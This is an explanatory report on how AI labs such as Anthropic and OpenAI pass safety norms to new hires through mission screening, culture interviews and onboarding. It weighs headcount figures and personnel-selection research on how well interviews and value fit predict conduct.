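# How AI labs pass safety norms to new hires: mission screening, onboarding and mentoring

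## What labs try to pass on, and to how many people

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some began as small groups of people who shared a view of the technology's dangers. Anthropic, for instance, was started in 2021 by former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety. It now has more than 5,000 staff, most of whom joined within the past year. Organizational psychologists use the word "socialization" for the whole process, planned or not, by which a newcomer learns an organization's norms. Here, a newcomer has been at a lab for less than one year, and a veteran for one year or more.

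Socialization matters to safety because a lab's written commitments depend on how its staff behave. Several labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. Such a policy has little effect unless staff run the tests properly and speak up when something is wrong.

### What a newcomer may acquire

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how staff act when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or convenience. Suppose an engineer is reviewing test results the night before a model's launch. One of the tests is an evaluation, a set of tasks that shows whether a model has a particular ability, in this case breaking into computer networks. She notices that a colleague set the time limit to ten minutes instead of ten hours. The model failed nearly every task, but it didn't have enough time to succeed, so the low score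 is weak evidence that it can't break into networks. A rerun would take two days, and nobody else has noticed the mistake. The safety norm is what she and her colleagues would expect of each other in this situation.

An engineer who finds a fault in a safety test before a launch needs to know that the safety framework makes release conditional on a valid result, and who takes reports of faults at eleven at night. A slide deck can teach her this, but the habit of reporting takes longer to form. An engineer who has reported twenty small faults, and has watched colleagues do the same, will probably report the next one without much thought. One who read the policy only once, in her first week, may decide that the score was probably right anyway. If the engineer does report the fault, the launch lead may reply that it is minor and that the launch will go ahead. She then has to be willing to object,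 which means repeating the point to someone who outranks her and, if that fails, taking it to his manager.

A lab can pass on some of these things and not others. Staff who know the rules and follow them by habit, but never object, will carry out the safety framework faithfully at first, but if a manager reinterprets it, they will follow the new interpretation.

Newcomers who are ready to object can also challenge the lab's own idea of what safety requires, which the lab may find less welcome. Ivan Vendrov held a junior role at Anthropic from late 2022 and began to doubt within weeks that commercial work, such as automating customer support, served the mission. According to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, which draws on his memoir, he found his colleagues' arguments persuasive, could not win any debate with them, told himself to find better evidence, and resigned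 after about eight months. Vendrov reconstructed much of this from memory and warns readers against taking it to describe the whole company. He also recalls leaders who could be receptive to criticism. If his account is fair, permission to object was not enough for a junior newcomer who faced more practised debaters.

People with more standing have disagreed in public and stayed. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the risks AI companies were taking, two colleagues used their own names to back parts of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.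 Because Hubinger runs a team, he may find it easier to speak openly than Vendrov did.

### Four channels and two theories

Labs pass on their norms through four main channels: screening, onboarding, writing and veteran staff. A mission screen is any step in hiring that accepts or rejects candidates based on their commitment to the lab's stated purpose. Anthropic's main one is a non-technical conversation about values and conduct that it calls the culture interview. Onboarding is the planned instruction and introductions of the first weeks or months. Writing includes founding documents, internal memos and leaders' posts on the company chat system. Veterans teach by example and correction, whether or not anyone has asked them to mentor.

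In practice the channels overlap. Vendrov recalls that Anthropic once surprised its staff by bringing in a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder posted on Slack that the dinner had made him uncomfortable and set the wrong tone, and that he would rather the company "just served rice and beans". The post was both a veteran's correction and a written message, and newcomers could learn something from it about money and purpose that they would have been unlikely to find in a handbook.

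One theory behind these methods concerns person–organization fit, the match between a person's values and those of the organization. Jennifer Chatman, a management scholar, set out an influential version in 1989, and later devised a way to measure fit with Charles O'Reilly and David Caldwell. People who know a firm well sort 54 short statements of values from most to least characteristic of the firm, and an employee sorts the same statements by personal preference. The employee's fit is the correlation between the two orderings. This single number can mislead a lab that cares about safety, because a candidate who closely matches the lab on ambition, candour and hard work may score well while caring little about the value the lab most wants to preserve.

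Employees may fit an organization because it hired people who already shared its values or because it changed their values after they joined. Outsiders can seldom tell which. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity during the public exchange over Coxon's resignation that, among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Perhaps senior employees were already worried when they joined, or became worried after years of working closely with the technology. Labs may also promote worried employees more readily. A lab deciding whether to put its effort into interviews or onboarding would need to separate these explanations, and Marks's remark is one person's impression, which isn't enough to separate them.

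Attraction–selection–attrition, a theory the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987, describes how an organization's staff as a whole grow more alike over time. People apply to places where they expect to find others like themselves, the organization chooses applicants who resemble its members, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Because the founders chose the first employees, the founders' outlook can persist long after they stop doing the hiring.

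There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety practices attract candidates. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*). Amodei has an interest in that explanation, and there are others. The average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the company's first public share sale, also in November, which gives people a reason to apply whatever they think about safety. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* that candidates follow whichever lab has the most admired model at the time.

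Attrition seems to have played a smaller part in determining who works at the labs. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, on the people whom labs hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. When an organization keeps four in five of its hires, any growing similarity among its staff probably comes mainly from who applied and whom it chose.

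### How many newcomers there are

Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of the year, evidently 2023. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had then grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year before it deliberately slowed hiring. A Fortune newsletter, apparently from early December 2025, put the headcount at about 2,300. Anthropic itself reported a headcount of about 5,300 as of 30 September 2026 in the prospectus for its share sale (page 228, according to a close reading of the filing in the newsletter thezvi).

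Other published counts fit less well. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives "more than 800" for the spring of 2025, which is true but out of date if Amodei's figure of 950 is right. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) still gave "more than 2,500", less than half the number Anthropic reported for the following month. The December newsletter gives about 500 staff for late 2023, while Pasricha and Amodei give 300.

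The headcount for September 2025 can also be estimated from the prospectus. Anthropic reported revenue per employee of $6.6 million for the latest twelve months and $1.4 million for the twelve months before. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, up 1,206 percent, so revenue for the same months of 2025 was about $2.5 billion. Dividing that by $1.4 million gives about 1,800 people. Including revenue from the last quarter of 2024, which also falls in the earlier twelve months, would raise the result somewhat. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* is consistent with this estimate, as it describes a company that tripled in size in a year.

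The increase in each count from about a year before is a rough minimum for the number of newcomers, because it leaves out people hired to replace those who left.

| Date | Anthropic staff | Staff about a year earlier | Newcomers, at least | Share of staff | Source for the later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 300 | 85 | 215 | 72% | Pasricha |
| November 2024 | 950 | 300 | 650 | 68% | Contrary Research |
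| December 2025 | 2,300 | 950 | 1,350 | 59% | Fortune |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | about 1,900 | 3,400 | 64% | thezvi |

By these figures, newcomers have outnumbered veterans at Anthropic since at least 2023, although the newcomers' share for 2024 falls to 47 percent if the company had 500 people at the end of 2023. But their number has grown greatly. In late 2023 there were about 30 newcomers for each of Anthropic's seven founders, few enough to know by name, and there are now nearly 500 for each.

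The investor Paul Kedrosky made the same point in terms of tenure. In a post of 19 November 2026, he estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there about nine months, and argued that so many recent hires could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) notes that this is his own analysis and that Anthropic has not disclosed such a figure.

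This can be checked against the headcounts. If nobody had ever left, the median employee on 30 September would have joined when the company passed 2,650 people, half of its 5,300. Anthropic added about 3,000 people between early December 2025 and the end of September 2026, or 300 a month. At that pace, it would have passed 2,650 in early January, just under nine months before the count. If the same pace continued until the date of Kedrosky's post, median tenure would then have been about nine and a half months.

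Departures shorten the median tenure because newer hires replace the people who leave. Retention of 80 percent over two years means that about one person in ten leaves each year, which shortens the median by less than a month. But SignalFire also found that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers in 2025 for each one it lost. A company that grew by 3,000 people at that ratio would have lost about 1,800 along the way, and its median tenure would be nearer six months. Losses that large are hard to reconcile with the retention figure, and the ratio covers only engineers. Nine months therefore looks about right, though it is more likely to be too long than too short. This check does not independently confirm the estimate, because Kedrosky also worked from the company's age and growth.

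OpenAI is larger, and the figures for it are less reliable. It had 770 employees when Pasricha counted, up from 375 that February. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report from March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Both numbers come from two unnamed people, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept to the plan. If it has, at least 44 percent of its staff at the end of the year will have joined since March. Most of the new hires were meant to work in product development, engineering, research and sales, so a safety norm at OpenAI would have to reach many people whose job titles have nothing to do with safety.

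Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit have no comparable series, because Alphabet and Meta report headcount only for the whole group. SignalFire's researchers described DeepMind's team as larger and longer-tenured than Anthropic's, and found that Google as a whole hired only 1.17 engineers for each one it lost. DeepMind may therefore have many more veterans for each newcomer, though a ratio for all of Google is weak evidence about one division.

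Anthropic's new hires are also increasingly experienced. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's internal data and interviewed 17 employees; two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic. They found that the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27 percent to 9 percent since early 2025, and that hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. An experienced hire may be quicker than a graduate to challenge a launch lead, but also brings years of habits from another employer, where staff may have been expected to respond to a faulty test on launch night by shipping and fixing it later.

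Because labs have so few veterans, people who have only just learned the norms soon help choose the next hires. Anthropic's interviewers need 30 days of tenure and multi-stage training in which they show that they understand the company's culture and values, according to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*.

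## How labs interview for values and mission

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, for technical and sales jobs alike. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, has said it has done this "since day one". *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that quotes her, describes the interview from the recollections of applicants, former employees and others who know the process.

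### Inside Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic's hiring process has up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarizes a Bloomberg Businessweek feature. One of them is the culture interview, though neither The Decoder nor Mills says where it comes in the order. A lab copying the method could hold it first, so that engineers don't spend hours testing people who will fail it. Holding it last would mean fewer culture interviews, but by then a hiring manager may have spent weeks on a candidate and will be reluctant to lose them.

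The interviewer is an employee nominated for the task, but Mills does not say who nominates them or on what grounds. The 30-day rule comes from Nick Lewis, who runs recruiting for Anthropic's sales and other commercial jobs. He was talking about interviewers in general when he spoke to SignalFire in July 2025. In *Mission as Management*, the consultant Kevin Meyer applies the rule to the culture interview, but nominated interviewers may well have to meet a higher bar than 30 days.

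Anthropic's interviewers also prepare with kickoff meetings and scorecard calibration, according to Heather Doshay, who works on recruitment at SignalFire. In a typical calibration exercise, several interviewers rate the same answer separately and then discuss where their scores differ, so that a four means roughly the same thing to each of them.

Anthropic hired at least 3,400 people in the year to September 2026. According to SignalFire, 88 percent of the people it offered technical jobs in 2025 accepted, as did 95 percent of those offered commercial jobs. If those rates still held, Anthropic made between 3,600 and 3,900 offers. Each recipient had presumably passed a culture interview, which works out to about 70 interviews a week, not counting those that candidates failed.

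Anthropic encourages candidates to prepare with its own AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) suggests that they ask Claude what the company values in candidates, based on its public information, and practise their answers with it. They may not use AI during a live interview unless the company says otherwise. Anthropic also uses Claude to develop interview questions and transcribe interviews, but says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions.

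The conversation covers the candidate's values, worldview and response to ethical dilemmas. Interviewers ask candidates to describe a dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. If a candidate says that a former manager wanted to leave a failed test out of a report to a customer, an interviewer can ask whom the candidate told, what the manager replied and whether the report included the test. The answers would give some evidence of whether the candidate objects, as the engineer with the faulty evaluation has to on launch night, when a colleague with more authority wants to move on.

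Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about the company, according to The Decoder. This makes it harder to pass the interview by praising the company, at least for candidates who don't know about the expectation. It also gives interviewers the difficult task of distinguishing thoughtful critics from people who don't care about the company's purpose.

A candidate who fails the culture interview has almost no chance of getting the job. Lewis told SignalFire that Anthropic was comfortable turning away even "top-tier talent" who did not connect with its mission and values. His claim is fairly strong because he recruits salespeople, for whom a lab might be tempted to relax the standard. But he gave no figures, and he was explaining his employer's success to start-up founders.

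Candidates who pass receive an offer they can't negotiate, which removes one of the moments in hiring when they would have to show how much money matters to them. When a candidate accepts because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, Fore reported in December 2026. He wants to push rivals into copying the practice. The request could also help a lab learn why people join, because candidates who have already accepted no longer need to impress an interviewer. They are more likely to answer candidly, though, if the lab asks an open question than if the chief executive suggests the reason.

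### The question about worthless stock

One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. The questions probably differed because, according to a former employee, Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them. Meyer quotes another version from a TIME profile of the company, in which the interviewer asks whether the candidate would be willing to lose the value of their stock if Anthropic held back models because it could not guarantee their safety.

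The wording of the question matters because a person can be miserable about losing a fortune and still think the decision was right. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do the most good while building a business that could sustain itself. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The answer describes a feeling and leaves open whether the candidate would have supported the decision. The interviewer could have found out by asking the version in TIME's profile, either at the start or as a follow-up.

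The question seems to have been added to an existing interview. Two former employees told Mills that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind indicate that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Some later reports turned the former employees' statement into a denial. Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic* says they disputed "the inclusion of this question", and Outlook Business says they disputed that it is part of the hiring process at all. Even their original statement may be true only of the interviews they knew about, since interviewers have some freedom over what to ask.

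The company may have had two reasons to add such a question as it grew. Early employees held stock that might never have been worth anything, so their willingness to lose it would have revealed little about them. Employees today may have a fortune to lose. According to one of Mills's sources, Dario Amodei had also begun to question whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

The hypothetical tests whether an employee would accept a choice Anthropic's leaders have already made to put safety over money, but a lab would also want to know whether the employee would oppose a launch lead who has chosen speed, as the engineer has to on launch night. A candidate could be sincerely willing to give up their stock and still keep quiet in front of that launch lead. The question about a past moral quandary comes closer to testing whether a candidate would speak up, provided that the interviewer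 asks what the candidate did as well as what they believed.

Candidates may also doubt that the company would ever make the sacrifice. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to Fore. He added that Anthropic had already given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In February 2026, however, the company rewrote its safety framework and dropped a binding commitment to pause development if it could not guarantee adequate safety. Meyer quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A candidate who raised this in reply to the stock question would be thinking critically about Anthropic, as the company says it wants, but how well the answer was received would depend on the interviewer.

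### What OpenAI's recruiters say they look for

OpenAI has described its hiring mainly in talks for job seekers. In *Event Replay* (2025), recorded that September, two members of OpenAI's recruiting staff explain the stages. Sarah Warkov, a sourcer, finds candidates, speaks to them on an introductory call and guides them through a technical screen. Red Avila, a recruiter, takes over for the final interviews and the offer. Warkov reviews more than 1,000 applicants a month for the robotics team.

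Much of what they look for is unrelated to safety. Warkov wants evidence that an applicant has taken a project from beginning to end, learned new fields quickly and achieved measurable results. She has searched for candidates among the winners of Rubik's Cube competitions. Avila said the happiest and most effective employees think like builders, owners and partners. They make things themselves, take responsibility for the outcome and share the credit.

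Both also want people who care about the company's purpose. Avila said that understanding the mission, feeling connected to it and believing in it push people further than a big title would. Warkov said OpenAI wants people to be concerned about the safety of what it is building, and called this "a huge thing that we look for" when speaking with candidates. She recruits engineers for robotics and previously recruited for products such as ChatGPT, so she probably didn't mean only safety researchers.

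A candidate can believe in a lab's mission without being concerned about safety. According to Avila, OpenAI wants to build transformative technology, make it accessible and ensure that the world benefits. Someone can believe in all of this and still see a two-day rerun of a safety test as a two-day delay to those benefits. A recruiter who asks only whether candidates believe in the mission would not learn which of them think this way. Anthropic has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its mission mentions safety. SignalFire summarizes that mission as ensuring that the world "safely transforms through AI", but a candidate may still give more weight to "transforms" than to "safely".

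Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of recruiting in 2025, had come from safety work. He had led Preparedness, the team that tests whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could pursue their own goals beyond human control. When the chief executive, Sam Altman, offered him a larger leadership role, he asked to become an intern instead. He spent three months writing code with the health team, mostly to measure how well models answer medical questions. The chief people officer then approached him about leading recruiting.

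In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), Candela says he took the job to help bring in people who are "really aligned with our mission". He argues that a large company whose people act independently can hold together only through culture, which he defines as what people do when you're not looking. Safety norms are needed for a similar reason, since nobody was watching when the engineer noticed the wrong time limit.

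Candela also praises OpenAI as a place where people act without "sitting around asking for permission". Whether that trait helps safety depends on what else a person cares about. An engineer who doesn't wait for permission might start the rerun at once, or decide on her own that the old score was good enough. So a lab that hires for initiative has more reason to find out how its candidates would use it.

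Candela's move shows that OpenAI was willing to put someone with a background in catastrophic risk in charge of hiring, but not how his interviewers weighed safety against coding skill. The talks don't show this either. OpenAI held them to attract applicants, and they are a poor guide to what happens in an interview. For Anthropic, Mills's article at least includes recollections from people who were in the interviews, though most are anonymous and each saw only a small part of the process.

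### What to ask

A lab that designs its own screen has to decide how much freedom to give its interviewers. Fixed questions let it compare candidates fairly. If one applicant is asked about losing all their stock and another about a small loss of revenue, the second can more easily sound committed, so their scores aren't comparable. Fixed questions also make it easier to spot a lenient interviewer, because the lab can see who gives high marks to answers that others mark low.

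Interviewers with more freedom to choose their questions can follow up on answers. When a candidate says they would put safety first, the interviewer learns almost nothing until they ask what the candidate would do if their own team's launch depended on it. Candidates can also prepare for fixed questions in advance. The stock question has appeared on Blind, in Axios and in newspapers around the world, so candidates can rehearse an answer alone or with a coach, and some applicants now pay coaches thousands of dollars.

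Anthropic's suggested questions fall between the two. A stricter compromise would use the same opening questions and rating scale for every candidate and let the interviewer choose the follow-ups. The scale would need to describe answers in some detail. For the moral quandary, a low score might go to a candidate who noticed a problem and said nothing, a middle score to one who raised it once, and a high score to one who kept raising it after a manager dismissed it. Without such descriptions, one interviewer might reward the Blind writer for honesty while another marked the same answer down for lack of commitment.

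The lab must also choose between asking about the past and asking about imagined situations. Interviewers can probe the details of what a candidate did in the past and sometimes check them with a former colleague. The candidate also wasn't trying to win a job offer at the time. Asking about the past suits Anthropic better than it might have a few years ago, because few of its technical hires are now junior, and most have worked somewhere long enough to have seen a conflict of this sort. But it puts graduates at a disadvantage, along with people whose previous employers behaved well. Some of the best examples may also be confidential.

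Interviewers can ask every candidate the same hypothetical question, even about a situation nobody has faced yet, such as a lab deciding to abandon its most profitable model. Meyer argues that asking people whether they would sacrifice something real for the mission reveals things that questions about past behaviour do not. He adds that something must actually be at stake. That is rarely true in an interview, because candidates don't own any of the lab's stock yet and lose nothing by saying they would give it up.

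A smaller hypothetical than the collapse of the whole company may work better, and it would be closer to the work an engineer would do. An interviewer could describe the launch-night problem, with the ten-minute time limit and the two-day rerun, and ask the engineer what she would do. The interviewer could then reply as the launch lead would, that the fault is minor and the launch is going ahead, and see whether she gave way. Few candidates would know in advance which answer the lab wanted, because a sensible engineer might first ask how dangerous the model could be, or whether a shorter test would settle the matter.

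### How much one interview should count

At Anthropic the culture interview works almost as a veto. A lab could instead average it with the other interview scores. If there are five rounds, each marked out of ten, a programmer who gets nine in four technical rounds and two in the culture interview averages 7.6, and beats a candidate who gets seven in everything. A lab that thinks no amount of programming skill makes up for indifference to safety should not use an average.

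A veto is also harder to override when a manager is under pressure to hire. Meyer observes that companies endorse selective hiring in principle but abandon it when a manager needs to fill a vacancy. If interview scores are averaged, the manager can argue for a candidate, perhaps by asking for another technical round to raise the average. That is harder to do when a failed culture interview ends the process. The veto works best when the interviewer does not report to the hiring manager and has no stake in filling the post.

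The drawback is that a single conversation can exclude someone whom every other interviewer wanted. A lab can reduce this risk by having two people judge each candidate, but then it has to decide what happens when they disagree. To illustrate the trade-off with invented error rates, suppose that each interviewer wrongly fails one in five suitable candidates and wrongly passes one in five unsuitable ones, and that the two make their mistakes independently.

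| Rule | Suitable candidates rejected | Unsuitable candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One interviewer decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two interviewers, either can reject | 36% | 4% |
| Two interviewers, both must reject | 4% | 36% |

A lab that most fears hiring the wrong person should let either interviewer reject a candidate, though it will lose more than a third of the suitable ones. A lab that is short of good applicants may prefer to reject only when both interviewers agree. In practice, the second opinion would help less than the table suggests, because interviewers who trained together will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may overrate a fluent speaker or underrate a blunt one.

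Anthropic says it uses Claude to transcribe interviews. If a lab has a transcript of the culture interview, it can get a second opinion without interviewing the candidate again. Another trained employee who hasn't met the candidate can rate the answers without knowing the first interviewer's score or how badly the team wants to fill the post. The lab could get a second rating for every rejection or only for the close ones.

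### Whom to screen

A mission screen for safety roles alone would take little effort, but it would miss most of the company. Anthropic had more than 600 open positions in the autumn of 2026, including about 120 in sales and 50 in safety, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero*, citing Fortune. Such a screen would have covered about one vacancy in twelve. It would probably have missed a launch lead, who can undo a conscientious safety engineer's work by overruling her.

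Josh Millet, the founder of Criteria Corp, which sells hiring tests, wrote for The State of AI that shared values predict who stays and "who speaks up when speaking up costs them something". He has a commercial interest in that being true. If he is right, screening for values is most useful in jobs where people may have to take a personal risk to speak up, and many of those are in engineering, product management and sales. A salesperson may be the first to learn that a customer wants to use a model for something the lab forbids, and may lose a large commission by reporting it.

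Screening everyone has drawbacks too. It takes interviewers thousands of hours each year, and it can exclude good people over opinions that have little to do with their work. Someone who runs the payroll may have no view about AI risk and may never face a conflict between safety and speed. If she needs the job, the interview mostly gives her a reason to pretend she has a view. Asking everyone the same questions may also leave a company with fewer employees who disagree with it.

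On the other hand, exceptions tend to multiply. If a lab exempts its payroll staff from the screen, other managers will soon argue that their own vacancies are just as remote from safety, and some of them will be wrong. People also change jobs within a company. Candela went from safety testing to health to recruiting in less than a year and a half, and someone who skipped the screen as a salesperson might later run a product launch.

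A lab could interview everyone but fit the questions to the job, so that a salesperson or a payroll specialist could answer well without having an opinion about superintelligence. It might ask the salesperson what she would do about a customer who wanted to use the lab's model for something the lab forbids, and the payroll specialist about a time someone pressed her to approve a payment that looked wrong.

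## Whether an interview can detect commitment to safety

Psychologists who study hiring judge an interview by comparing candidates' scores with how well the same people later do the job. They usually express the result as a correlation, where 1 means the scores predict performance perfectly and 0 means they predict it no better than chance. Most of this research concerns ordinary job performance, so a lab has to work out how much of it applies to whether an engineer would delay a launch over a faulty test.

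### How well interviews predict performance

A structured interview has fixed questions and a set rating scale, while in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. In a widely cited 1998 summary, the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that the field had greatly overestimated how well its methods work, and in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) they put the revised figures at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

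Much of their argument concerns a statistical adjustment. When an employer hires only people who scored well on a test, the scores of those hired vary less than the scores of all applicants, which lowers the measured correlation between score and performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers had given the test to existing employees, whom the employer had chosen on other grounds. Those employees' scores varied almost as much as applicants' would have, so the correlations needed little adjustment. Earlier reviewers had often applied a large adjustment to every study.

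To see what the revised figures mean in practice, suppose that half of all candidates would perform well and that a lab hires the half with the highest interview scores. About 56 percent of its hires would perform well if the interviews were unstructured and about 64 percent if they were structured, compared with 50 percent if it hired at random. These estimates assume that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Structured interviews predicted performance better on average than any other method Sackett and colleagues compared, including intelligence tests and samples of work, but employers who use them will still make many disappointing hires.

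These figures are also averages. In roughly one setting in ten, the correlation would be below 0.18 for a structured interview and about zero or negative for an unstructured one. Anthropic's partly scripted culture interview may predict performance better than an unstructured one, but a lab can't assume that its own interview predicts it as well as the average structured one.

Sackett and colleagues found that the best predictors of job performance tend to draw on the job itself. Asking candidates to do some of the work, or to describe a time when they did something similar, generally predicts performance better than measuring a broad trait such as conscientiousness. This favours giving candidates the launch-night problem over asking how much they worry about AI. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, Hough and Oswald's commentary on this work, discusses whether a test measures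 the same thing as the outcome it is supposed to predict.

Job performance may be a poor measure of commitment to safety. It is often judged by a supervisor's rating, and a supervisor who wanted to launch on time might give a lower rating to an engineer who insisted on a two-day rerun. An interview that predicted those ratings well could then favour candidates who would have let the matter drop. Integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and attitudes to breaking rules, come closer to measuring what a lab wants, but their average correlation of 0.31 is also with overall job performance. Someone who would never pad an expense claim might still accept a launch lead's assurance that a fault is minor.

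### Shared values, satisfaction and staying

Research on person–organization fit is more relevant to culture interviews, because it deals mostly with values. Two meta-analyses pool the results of much of this research. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005), in *Consequences of Individuals’ Fit at Work*, drew on 172 studies of how people fit their jobs, organizations, colleagues and supervisors. Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006), in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, looked only at fit with the organization and asked whether employers should use it to choose staff.

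| What fit with the organization was compared with | Kristof-Brown and colleagues | Arthur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Attachment to the organization | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Intending to stay | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Actually staying | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Overall job performance | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Doing assigned tasks well | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Helping beyond assigned tasks | 0.27 | 0.22 |

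Employees who fit their organization are happier and more attached to it, but they do the job only slightly better. Arthur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between fit and performance, and even that small link came partly through attitudes. The correlation fell to 0.06 once they accounted for satisfaction, attachment and the intention to stay. None of their performance results came from job applicants, so those results are weak evidence of how well a fit test would work in hiring.

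The evidence that fit keeps people in their jobs is weaker than the evidence that it makes them want to stay. Arthur and colleagues had only eight samples that recorded who left, and the results varied so much that fit might make no difference in some organizations. For fit on values alone, the correlation rose to 0.38, but this was based on only five samples with 942 people. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found almost no relation (0.03) between fit and how long people had worked for their employer. A lab that screens for values may therefore keep its staff a little longer, but it would be unwise to count on this.

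Helping beyond one's assigned tasks looks like the most relevant outcome, since nobody had assigned the engineer to check her colleague's time limit. But its link with fit may depend heavily on who did the rating. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between fit and helpful conduct when one person rated both, but only 0.06 when different people did. The second figure comes from just three samples, but the difference suggests that people who think an employee fits in also tend to give that employee credit for being helpful.

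Attachment to an employer could also work against a safety norm. An engineer devoted to the lab may report a fault because she wants the lab to live up to its principles, or keep quiet because she doesn't want to embarrass it. The correlation of 0.51 would be the same in either case.

Employees' values may fit their employer's because of whom it hired or because of what happened afterwards. *Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991) examined both routes by following 171 new auditors through their early careers at eight of the largest American accounting firms and comparing each recruit's values with the firm's. Chatman found that recruits whose values matched settled in faster and were more satisfied. Later researchers also cite the study as evidence that what a firm does after hiring affects fit. So if staff share a lab's values after a year there, that doesn't prove that the interview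 chose well.

Auditors are a useful comparison because they sometimes have to tell a paying client that its accounts are wrong. But an auditor who settles in quickly won't necessarily stand up to a client, and neither Chatman's study nor the meta-analyses measured what people did when safety cost their employer money. A lab that cites this research to support its culture interview can reasonably claim that it will have more contented staff, but it would need other evidence to claim that they will speak up.

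### How well interviewers read a candidate's values

Even if shared values did lead to safer conduct, an interviewer would still have to recognize them. Cable and Judge (1997), in *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, tested this with recruiters who were hiring students at an American university. After the interviews, the recruiters described each applicant using a 40-statement version of the sorting method that Chatman had devised with O'Reilly and Caldwell. The applicants later used the same method to describe themselves, and the recruiters used it to describe their companies. Cable and Judge could then compare how well each applicant actually matched the company with how well the recruiter thought the applicant matched it. They had usable results for 93 recruiter-applicant pairs, involving 38 recruiters.

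Recruiters' judgments of fit were only weakly correlated with applicants' actual match with the company, at 0.25. If the recruiters had picked the half of applicants who seemed to match best, about 58 percent of those picked would have been in the half that actually matched best, on the same bell-curve assumption as before. Yet these judgments strongly influenced job offers. No applicant rated in the bottom two of five categories got an offer, compared with 12 percent in the third category, 48 percent in the fourth, and four of the five people in the top one. A recruiter's personal liking for an applicant had about five times as much influence on the offer as the applicant's actual match. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a similar gap when they pooled several studies. Job offers had a correlation of 0.50 with perceived fit, but only 0.03 with fit that researchers calculated by comparing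 separate descriptions of the person and the organization.

Anthropic's interviewers may do better than these recruiters, who had to judge everything about an applicant in one campus interview. A culture interview covers only values and conduct, and Anthropic trains the people who hold it. But the recruiters had worked for their companies for eight years on average and had been interviewing for seven, while Anthropic's minimum tenure for interviewers is 30 days. An interviewer who is still learning the lab's values will find it harder to tell who shares them, and may instead judge candidates by how pleasant they are to talk to.

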